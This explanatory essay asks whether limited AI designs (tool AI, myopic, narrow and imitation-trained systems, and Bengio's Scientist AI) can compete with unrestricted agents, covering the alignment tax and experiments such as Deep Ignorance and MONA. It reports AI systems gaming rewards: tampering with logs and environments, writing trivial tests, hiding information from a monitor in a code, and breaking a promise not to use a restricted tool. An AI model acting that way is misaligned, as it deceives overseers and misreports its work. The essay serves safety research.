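# Can limited, safer AI compete with unrestricted AI?

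## What is limited AI, and why might it fall behind?

Limited AI is AI whose developers restrict its goals, knowledge, skills or freedom to act to make it safer. Unrestricted AI is built for the best results without a given safety limit. "Unrestricted" is a relative term, since every system in use has some limits. For example, an AI that is allowed to run programs but not spend money is unrestricted compared with one that may only answer questions, but limited compared with one that may also spend money.

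Holden Karnofsky, formerly co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed whether limited AI could compete in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He guessed that people will eventually build very powerful AIs whose limits make them relatively safe, but that AIs without such limits will eventually be more powerful. If both guesses are right, the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep to limited AIs until they know how to make the stronger ones safe. Karnofsky thought it very hard to predict how cautious the world would be.

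Limits are appealing because tests may not reveal whether a capable enough AI is safe. It might behave well because it is safe, or because good behaviour benefits it while humans are watching, and the two cases look alike from the outside. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references to check. Some applicants are honest and some are schemers. A child who can't tell them apart could still restrict what the new hire knows or may decide, and hope the new hire can run the company anyway.

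### Rewarding imitation and rewarding results

Karnofsky's main example compares two ways developers might train an AI to write code. Both use trial and error. The AI attempts a task, gets a reward if it does well, and the training process adjusts its neural network to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. In imitation training, the AI earns its reward by writing what a particular human would have written in the same situation. In outcome-based training, it earns its reward by writing whatever code achieves some goal X, including code much better than any human could come up with.

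The second task raises a worry about what Karnofsky calls "aims". An AI has an aim, in his sense, if it makes calculations, choices and plans selected to reach a particular state of the world, as a chess program aims at checkmate. Outcome-based training rewards whatever leads the supervisor to record the desired outcome. Karnofsky's August 2022 post *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes an AI that writes a program and also tampers with the development environment, so that the program seems to work better than it does. Supervisors who miss the tampering will reward it, and so unintentionally train the AI to look for things that supervisors miss. He fears that if the AI is capable enough and its goal open-ended enough, such training will produce a system that deceives and overpowers people when they stand between it and its aim.

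Imitation leaves much less room for this. The AI loses reward whenever it departs from what the human would have done, so it gains nothing from a strange and brilliant trick. But this also limits how good the AI can get. An AI that perfectly imitates a good programmer is a good programmer, perhaps a very fast and cheap one, whereas an AI rewarded for results can keep improving as long as somebody can measure better results. Karnofsky gave no measurements, but he guessed that in a competitive world people would get more done, faster, with something like rewarding results, and he allowed that imitation might work better at first.

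The August post also describes a middle course, process-based training, in which the AI produces a plan and humans reward it if the plan makes sense to them, regardless of what would happen if someone carried it out. The AI can still cheat, but only by fooling the people who read the plan. This leaves it far fewer ways to cheat than if its reward depended on everything that determines whether the plan succeeds in the world. The plan can include ideas no human would have had, but not ideas its readers can't appreciate, and some of the best ideas may be of that kind.

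### What each limit takes away

Changing the reward is one way to limit an AI. Karnofsky lists several others, each of which removes a different element of the catastrophe he envisions.

One way to limit an AI is to leave certain information out of its training data. The August post describes systems that lack "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what they are and what circumstances they are in. An AI that knows it is in training and will later work with less supervision can behave well until then and badly afterwards. Without that knowledge, it has no way to time its misbehaviour.

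A myopic AI has aims that extend only into the near future. The term also covers AI trained only on near-term rewards. If an AI's aims extend only to this afternoon, deceiving its supervisors today to gain power next year would not help it achieve them.

Narrow AI has only a particular set of skills. Karnofsky's example is a system that can help with safety research but doesn't understand human psychology, so it can't manipulate the people it works for, whereas a myopic AI would lack the motive to. Finally, an unambitious AI has aims it can satisfy fairly easily. Even if its training goes wrong and gives it an aim nobody intended, the result is odd behaviour on a small scale, because taking over the world would gain it nothing more.

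None of these limits makes an AI aligned. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what humans want, regardless of how competent it is. A limited AI can fail this test and still be fairly safe. Karnofsky gives the example of a myopic AI that aims to gain power, but only over the next few hours, so its bad aim doesn't matter much. This protection lasts only as long as the limit does. A developer who lengthens the AI's horizon to make it more useful, or teaches it psychology so that it can handle customers, gets an AI with the same bad aims and new abilities.

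These limits would reduce performance, because long projects need long horizons and a great deal of valuable work involves understanding people. Karnofsky suggests combining limited AIs into teams as a partial remedy. One slow AI might weigh hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code. Developers could then train a second, faster AI to imitate its choices, getting much of the quality in a fraction of the time. Other AIs could summarise the analysis or hand out parts of the task. A large enough team might be much more powerful than any of its members. Karnofsky adds that it might also be more dangerous, depending on the details. This seems right, because a narrow AI's safety depends on what it can't do, and a team of narrow AIs with different skills may be able to do those things.

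### The bridging plan

Karnofsky argues that limited AI could be useful even if unrestricted AI eventually becomes more powerful. It has to be good enough, for long enough, to do large amounts of research on how to make the next, less limited systems safe. He also mentions other uses, such as patching the security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit, or building demonstrations that convince people of the risks. The August post adds reverse-engineering another AI's internal state, a narrow problem that a system could perhaps solve without knowing much about its own situation.

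He raises the main objection himself. An AI that can do safety research can probably also do research on making AI bigger and more capable, which would add to the safety problems left to solve. So having the right kind of AI is not enough. The leading developers would also have to use it for safety research first, and hold off on more powerful systems until they could make them safe. Nothing about the limited AI guarantees that companies in competition would do this.

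### The earlier proposal of tool AI

Karnofsky was much less worried about competition a decade earlier. In an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and backer of AI safety work, on 15 May 2011, he described an advanced AI that would work something like Google Maps (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He published the idea on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that wanted to build AI with provably friendly goals.

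Google Maps compares many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The software never drives the car. Karnofsky (2012) generalised this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Today, "tool AI" means AI that gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person, while an "agent" pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself. A tool always has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out the AI's actions before they take effect.

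Karnofsky thought that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. Practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also thought, though he wasn't highly confident, that intelligence works by listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, developers could make an AI safer with almost no extra effort by leaving out the instruction to act.

Tallinn had already raised two difficulties. The first was that a tool is only a short step from an agent, because anyone could write a trivial "master program" that keeps asking the tool what to do next and does it. (Engineers now call this a scaffold, meaning ordinary code that controls when a model is called and what is done with its output.) Karnofsky conceded that the step was probably, though not definitely, easy. The second difficulty was competition. Tallinn wrote on 25 May 2011 that if several such tools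 existed, their owners would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each tool spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think it very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner of a tool that powerful to take control of the world before any drawn-out contest could begin. In the 2012 post, he gave a similar reply to people who predicted a race to build agents. He argued that anyone who joined such a race would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That reply offers a way to deal with reckless developers, but it doesn't show that there will be few of them, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued at length that agents would outcompete tools.

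By 2022 Karnofsky had come to think the safe option would probably lose on performance. A change in how developers build AI probably explains much of this shift. In 2011 he found it hard to imagine anyone producing general intelligence by trial and error, which he thought would need a perfect simulation of the real world. He expected humans to write the crucial algorithm, and a programmer who writes the algorithm can leave out the line that says "execute". In 2022 he described trial and error as the ordinary way to build an AI, with developers mostly unable to follow what happens inside it. An AI built that way may have no "execute" line to leave out.

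### The alignment tax

Researchers call what developers give up for safety the alignment tax. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines it as the extra money, developers' time and computing power that an aligned AI system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus any lost performance. Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described it in a 2019 talk as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry. Limiting an AI imposes the same kind of tax, even if the AI isn't aligned.

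If there is no alignment tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment destroys all of the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and no useful AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, and Christiano distinguishes two responses to it. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers will accept it without much persuasion. Under Karnofsky's bridging plan, companies and governments would accept the tax for a limited period, in the hope that the limited AI will reduce it to that level.

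Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote.

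A performance tax can be expressed as a monetary cost. If the safer model does worse at some task but catches up by making two attempts each time and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent because it doesn't subtract the attempt that the untaxed model would have made anyway.) The tax can also be negative, when alignment training makes a model more useful to its customers.

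A small tax can decide a close race, but its effect depends on how large it is compared with the lead of the firm that pays it. Suppose two firms sell equally good coding AIs, and each charges what a job costs it to run. The first firm's AI costs $1.00 a job. The second firm's would cost the same, but a safety limit raises its cost by 5 percent, to $1.05. A customer with ten million jobs a year would pay $500,000 extra for the limited AI, and would leave if switching is easy. If the second firm had better engineers and could run a job for $0.92 before adding the limit, the same 5 percent would bring its cost to about $0.97, and it would keep the customer.

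Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, especially for models that customers use through a programming interface and can easily replace. But he made an exception for AI that does alignment research, which has no customers to lose and is the use Karnofsky had in mind for limited AI. If the alignment research for each new generation of AI would cost 1 percent of that generation's development budget without the tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to only 11 percent. Leike wrote that, depending on the numbers, a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, so long as the taxes don't compound from one generation to the next.

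This helps the bridging plan a good deal, because a limited AI could be far less efficient than its rivals and still do the work, but it doesn't help with delay. Leike wrote that if safety research falls behind the growth of AI's abilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he expected to be a very difficult coordination problem.

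## Why would agents outcompete tools?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage because a human in the loop becomes a bottleneck. He also argues that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute and what to learn from gets better even at answering questions, which is the tool's own job.

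The economic argument is hard to refute wherever speed or labour costs matter. The intelligence argument is weaker than it seems, because most of the choices it relies on don't require an AI that acts in the world or has long-term goals.

### The human bottleneck

Suppose an AI spends 54 minutes on a job and a person spends 6 minutes reviewing it. If a better AI does its part in 1 minute, the job takes 7 minutes instead of 60, so it is about 8.6 times faster. Without review, it takes 1 minute and is 60 times faster. Even an AI that worked instantly couldn't make the reviewed job more than 10 times faster, because the 6 minutes of review would remain.

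This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Making a fraction p of a job s times faster makes the whole job 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s is, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Branwen applies the law to high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the trading program can at most double the speed of its decisions, and faster rivals will take its profits.

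The example also shows how a small alignment tax can become large as AI improves, even if the safeguard stays the same. Six minutes of review adds 11 percent to a job that takes 54 minutes, but 600 percent once the job takes only 1 minute.

Except in areas like trading or war, where elapsed time matters a great deal, a firm can make up for the delay by hiring more reviewers and running many jobs at once, though it then pays more in wages. A firm can also check only some of the work. If a person reviewed one job in ten, the average job would take 1.6 minutes and the firm would regain most of the speed. But the other nine jobs would go ahead without human approval, so the AI would no longer be a tool.

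Branwen also doubts that reviewers will stay useful. His example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested, but still added a good deal. By around 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Reviewers who rarely find errors also lose the skill of finding them.

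Chess may exaggerate the problem. The human on a chess team was there to improve the moves, and everyone knew the program was trying to win. In Karnofsky's proposal, the human is also there to catch an AI with bad aims. A person who can't improve the AI's decisions might still be some help in catching bad aims, though it is hard to spot a harmful plan without understanding it.

Branwen accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He still expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, because people usually want the result rather than advice they have to carry out themselves.

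### Choosing what to learn

Some examples are far more informative than others, so an AI that chooses its own data can learn from fewer of them. Suppose an AI has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, and can learn whether any given number lies above or below it. If it receives numbers at random, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the cutoff to within a thousandth. If it picks each number itself, it can halve the remaining range every time, so ten are enough. In general, for an allowed error of ε, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε when they are random and only with log(1/ε) when the AI chooses them. Branwen cites this kind of result as a simple case of how choosing data can help an AI learn.

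He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, a technique called attention, or spend longer on hard problems than on easy ones. It can select the examples it trains on, request new ones, or run experiments. Some tasks can hardly be learned without such choices. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a robot has to try something, check what came close, and try again.

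Branwen's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of human players in a database of games. Branwen estimates that this imitation training brought it to the level of a professional player. The developers then rewarded it for winning games against itself. It explored positions that never appeared in the human games and became stronger than any human.

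This is good evidence that outcome-based training can beat imitation training, as Karnofsky guessed. It is weaker evidence that agents would outcompete tools, because AlphaGo learned by acting only in simulated games, and the finished program can run as a tool that recommends moves and lets a person decide whether to play them. Go is also unusually well suited to this training, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won.

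YouTube made a similar change to a commercial product. It had recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, and it switched to a reinforcement-learning method (training by reward) that accounts for what each recommendation leads the user to do later. Branwen quotes a 2019 talk in which the work's lead author called this "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". Here too, the gain came from rewarding results, not from removing human reviewers.

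### Does the larger set always win?

Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions, so every possible tool is also a possible agent. The best possible agent must therefore perform at least as well as the best possible tool.

The mathematics is right, but developers get whichever member of A their training finds, which may not be the best one, and a larger set can be harder to search. Branwen acknowledges that his proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data. He expects agents to outperform tools as computing power and datasets grow, so his claim is mainly about the long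 run.

V also leaves out harm. Suppose the best tool earns its developer $100 million and harms nobody, while the best agent earns $120 million and does $50 million of expected damage to other people. The agent earns more, but after subtracting the damage, the tool is better by $30 million. If V included the damage, the inequality would still hold, because A contains the tool too, but it wouldn't be a reason to build anything other than the tool. A developer who doesn't have to pay for the damage, though, will still prefer the agent.

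A more basic problem is that Branwen counts as actions some operations that need no goal beyond the current answer. One is attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Developers usually train it by ordinary backpropagation, which works out how much each part of the network contributed to an error and adjusts it. Another is a network's decision about how long to work on a problem. Its developers penalize each extra step slightly, and the calculation ends when the network answers. Even the search for the cutoff, which chooses its own questions, ends after ten.

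A myopic AI could do all of this, and so could a tool in Karnofsky's sense, which only has to leave actions in the outside world to a person. Branwen has in mind a much more restricted system that learns from a fixed dataset and then maps inputs to outputs. He is probably right that such a system would fall behind, but a developer who wants a safe tool doesn't have to restrict it that much.

An AI can't always learn how a new compound behaves by analysing existing data more closely, so somebody may have to make the compound and run a real experiment. A tool can recommend the experiment and a person can run it, but then the person is a bottleneck again, and the argument about intelligence becomes the economic argument. A research programme might also require planning far ahead, because an early experiment may be useful only for the later ones it makes possible.

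Branwen has a better point about Google Maps, which Karnofsky gives as an example of a tool. The software doesn't drive, but drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic. He has no doubt that Google also tests variations on its users to increase usage, and he concludes that commercial use has turned the product into a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Whether or not this describes Google Maps fairly, a company can train a product on the results of its advice without ever letting it act. Leaving every action to a person would then do little to prevent the product from acquiring its own aims.

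### Services, specialists and narrow systems

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an expanding range of services that perform particular tasks. His slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe research and development as a collection of tasks too, so AI can automate it and develop new services as people need them. Together, these services would have the generality that others expect from a single agent. In Branwen's summary, the economic claim is that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency.

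The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Branwen quotes, thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, partly because the tasks would change before anyone finished. Automated development largely answers this objection, because it could keep up with the changes. But some customers want something open-ended. With separate services, a person who wants an AI to make money with little supervision would have to work out which ones to use and when, and would probably rather buy an agent.

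Drexler's model doesn't rule out agents outcompeting tools. He treats agents as one kind of product among the services and denies that progress has to come from them, in a sentence quoted on the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* page. This suggests that AI can advance without agents, but it doesn't show that customers will choose to do without them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak instead replied to Branwen that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his view, it is hard to find a better way of turning computing power into intelligence than training an AI to predict static data, because a developer can't run trillions of training steps if the AI has to act and wait for a reward each time. He called the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9 percent of the computing power in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022,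 with a light adapter on top to make it a useful chatbot.

If most of a model's capability comes from prediction, though, an agent built on the same predictor has that capability too. Barak's argument suggests that a tool could contain as much knowledge as an agent, but that wouldn't make the tool any faster to use, and he didn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. Training has also shifted away from pure prediction since GPT-3.5. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists compute-intensive reinforcement learning among the standard additions to predictive training.

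A forum commenter replying to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an earlier essay by Barak and Ben Edelman, agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined decisions. The commenter thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems, meaning ones with limited, short-term goals, could significantly postpone the point at which misalignment becomes fatal, but not indefinitely.

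One reason for doubt is that training can unintentionally lengthen an AI's time horizon. Suppose developers reward a coding AI for how well its software seems to do in the first hour after release, and the AI learns to tamper with the logs. Weeks later, the developers discover this and use the incidents in training as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover, which requires it to care about much more than the first hour.

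The developers could avoid this by judging the code without running it, as in process-based training. But running code is such a useful test that a firm would be reluctant to give it up while its competitors kept it. Bad software hurts the firm's business, so it has a reason to stop the AI's tampering. However, retraining the AI on the discovered cases is an easy fix that could remove the visible problem even if the AI hadn't learned the right lesson.

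### Scientist AI

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has tried to design a predictor that never receives this sort of reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. The group hoped it could speed up human research, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

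They also argue that such a system could design experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. This is plausible for a single experiment. If two theories predict different results, a system that knows both predictions can identify the experiment as informative without having a stake in the outcome.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers would first convert their sources into labelled records. A web page that asserts X would become a record that the page's author asserted X, which leaves open whether X is true. Developers would then train a predictor to estimate how probable any statement is, given a fixed set of these records. They would never reward the predictor during training, or select one version over another, for the effects of people using its answers.

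Any agency would go into the scaffold, where people could read and audit it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reached a set threshold, the scaffold would withhold the answer. This design goes further than Karnofsky's tool, which left out the instruction to act but placed no condition on how developers trained the part that does the thinking.

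The safety case relies on a theorem that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors that fit the data about equally well, and C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small, because nothing in training rewards those errors. They can't compute either number in practice, so how convincing the theorem is depends on how convincing these two expectations are.

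They also consider the objection that agents would outcompete such a system because a competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt. They reply that the whole system can do these things even if the predictor has no goals. The scaffold can search databases and run programs. If a learned component chooses the searches, its developers should train it to improve the predictions, not to achieve effects in the world. This would preserve many of the choices that Branwen thought made agents more intelligent.

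It would also reduce the delay from human review. In the earlier example, if an automated check took 1 minute instead of the reviewer's 6, the job would take 2 minutes. That is 30 times faster than the original, compared with 8.6 times faster with the human reviewer. It is still half the speed of an unchecked AI, but the delay is much smaller, and faster computers could reduce it further.

The design gives up training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback on results, which is how AlphaGo and YouTube's recommender improved. Bengio and colleagues say such training would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. They also wouldn't start from an existing language model, so a developer would lose that head start. They don't show how much these choices would reduce performance. They state what the conversion of sources must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and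 their accuracy guarantees apply as data and computing power grow without limit. Competitive performance depends on further assumptions that they haven't yet tested.

Genewein and colleagues accept that highly capable AI needn't be an agent, and they mention Scientist AI and myopic AI as possibilities. But they expect economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, which is slow and expensive, and they think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. This is a forecast, though the time and expense of human review would suggest the same outcome.

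They also warn that a question-answering system is a kind of agent, whose actions are its answers. If its goal is to minimise future prediction error, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. Bengio's group tries to remove that incentive by training only on a fixed dataset, so the predictor gains nothing in training from changing the events it predicts.

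The two groups disagree less about autonomy than it might seem. A company could put a Scientist AI inside a scaffold that runs a business around the clock without anyone approving its decisions. This would meet the economic demand for autonomy, and the Scientist AI might still make honest predictions. But the system's safety would depend on the scaffold, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

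## How much performance do safety limits cost?

To measure how much a limit reduces performance, researchers need two systems that differ only in that limit, and a measure of performance that neither can cheat. Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions. In the best one, researchers removed dangerous knowledge from a model's training data and found no loss of performance outside the removed field. The evidence on myopia comes from small settings that researchers designed to go wrong, and the evidence on imitation and narrow skills is even less direct.

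### Missing knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models without knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same architecture and differed only in the documents they were trained on.

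The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the dangerous topics. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in. A small classifier then checks whether the rest are about the dangerous topics. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train a model.

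The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when given all the options together, perhaps because some multiple-choice questions contain clues to their answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was about zero and the development tax was small.

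The limit was also hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden topics, and the models remained resistant to learning the material for 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps of such retraining.

Biologists might notice worse performance, though. In the last phase of training, the blocklist flagged 9.4 percent of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. A developer who relied on the blocklist alone would therefore discard a lot of harmless biology text. The models were also small and were tested only on short questions, so a loss that appears only in long research projects or in much larger models would not have shown up.

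A bigger problem is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the right passage, and a web search can supply one. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage. A developer who wants to keep the model from using such information may have to restrict what it can look up, and that could reduce performance far more than the filter does. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could benefit from the same weakness by giving only trusted biologists access to a database of sensitive material.

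Karnofsky had a different gap in mind, where the AI doesn't understand its own situation. Removing virology knowledge hurts performance little, but we can't infer much from that about the effect of removing an AI's knowledge of its situation. A coding assistant rarely needs virology, but an AI that does safety research would probably need to know how developers train and test language models. Removing that knowledge could make it much worse at its job. The AI might also work out its situation from whatever the filter missed.

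### Myopia

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to train an AI on short-term rewards without making it useless for long tasks. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose actions that maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA maximises r₁ + a₁ instead. Here a₁ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the current step will be later on. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the step actually led to.

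The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look promising to the overseer. This training resembles the process-based training Karnofsky described. It gives the AI no reason to set up a trick that would succeed three steps later, unless the overseer mistakes the setup for good work.

In the main experiment, a language model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family received a programming problem in plain English. It first wrote test cases for the solution and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so that almost any code could pass them.

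A made-up example shows why. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point whether they are thorough or trivial, and code earns up to 1 point depending on the share of tests it passes. If the model's code passes 60 percent of thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total is 1.6 points with thorough tests and 2 with trivial tests, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. With MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 points for their future usefulness and trivial ones 0.1, in addition to the 1 point for validity, thorough tests earn 1.5 points and trivial ones 1.1, so training favours thorough tests.

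In this example, MONA earns 20 percent less of the original reward but produces better software. Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the model ten times with each method. The MONA models scored lower on the reward used in ordinary training but much higher on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Those tests are the measure that matters, so the alignment tax was negative.

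MONA produced similar results in two other settings. In one, a model reviewed loan applications under a monitor that looked for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality in a hidden code, and MONA didn't. In the other, a simple agent moved blocks around a grid while a camera recorded its score. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera so it could score twice.

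These results can't show how much performance MONA would lose in general, because the researchers chose settings in which ordinary training leads to cheating. The loss should be largest where the ordinary reward is accurate and the best strategies are hard to understand. For example, when AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method rules out strategies nobody understands, whether good or bad. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the AI systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited.

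With MONA, the overseer works during training, so the finished AI doesn't have to wait for human review. Producing a forecast could even take an entire research project, and the overseer could be another AI. Fairly noisy forecasts also worked well in the experiments. But when the overseer's approval depended on what had actually happened, the cheating could return. A firm could be tempted to use results this way, because checking forecasts against them is an obvious way to improve the forecasts.

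### Imitation and rewards for results

AlphaGo surpassed human players after its developers moved from imitation to rewards for winning. This gives only a rough idea of how much performance a system loses when it is limited to imitation, because the second stage built on the first and added more training.

A game of Go has a clear winner, so success is easy to measure. When developers can't measure success as accurately, rewarding results may teach an AI to pursue high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rather than what the developers intend. This is hard to detect because both goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

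In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows the wishes of a grader or those of OpenAI's leaders. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and papers to give two copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents saying the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

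In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The researchers ran this test on two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. These are the percentages of attempts in which each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
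| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it saw any of the documents, so it hadn't learned to lie from the documents. But it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that the model was trustworthy.

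The trend also appeared in questions with no right answer, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

This would plausibly happen because a trick that works in only one kind of task earns rewards only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn them in every task. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes this habit more likely to emerge. If the toy model is right, the breadth that makes a general AI valuable may also make it more inclined to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the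 training pressures that make some traits more common.

The effect isn't universal, however. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little of the training for the habit to form, but that is a guess. Højmark and colleagues didn't test a model trained purely by imitation, so their results don't show how much of the problem imitation would avoid.

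Grader-pleasing also makes the performance lost to safety limits harder to measure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as copying text to raise their scores or appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases their normal performance scores stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts spread. If an unrestricted AI beats a limited one by ten points on a benchmark, some of those points may come from cheating, as happened in the MONA experiment. The limit would then reduce real performance by less than ten points, and might improve it.

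### Narrow skills

A narrow system can be extremely good at its job without any broader skills, as AlphaGo was at Go. But the match against Lee Sedol only compared AlphaGo with a human, so the result doesn't show whether a general-purpose AI with the same computing power would have played better or worse.

Go is also unusually easy to separate from other skills. A Go player doesn't need to persuade anyone or choose its own projects. Karnofsky's example of a narrow AI was a safety researcher that doesn't understand human psychology. Such a researcher would be harder to build than a Go player, because much of what safety researchers read was written by people arguing with one another, and some of the failures they study involve deceiving people.

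### A geometric model of the tax

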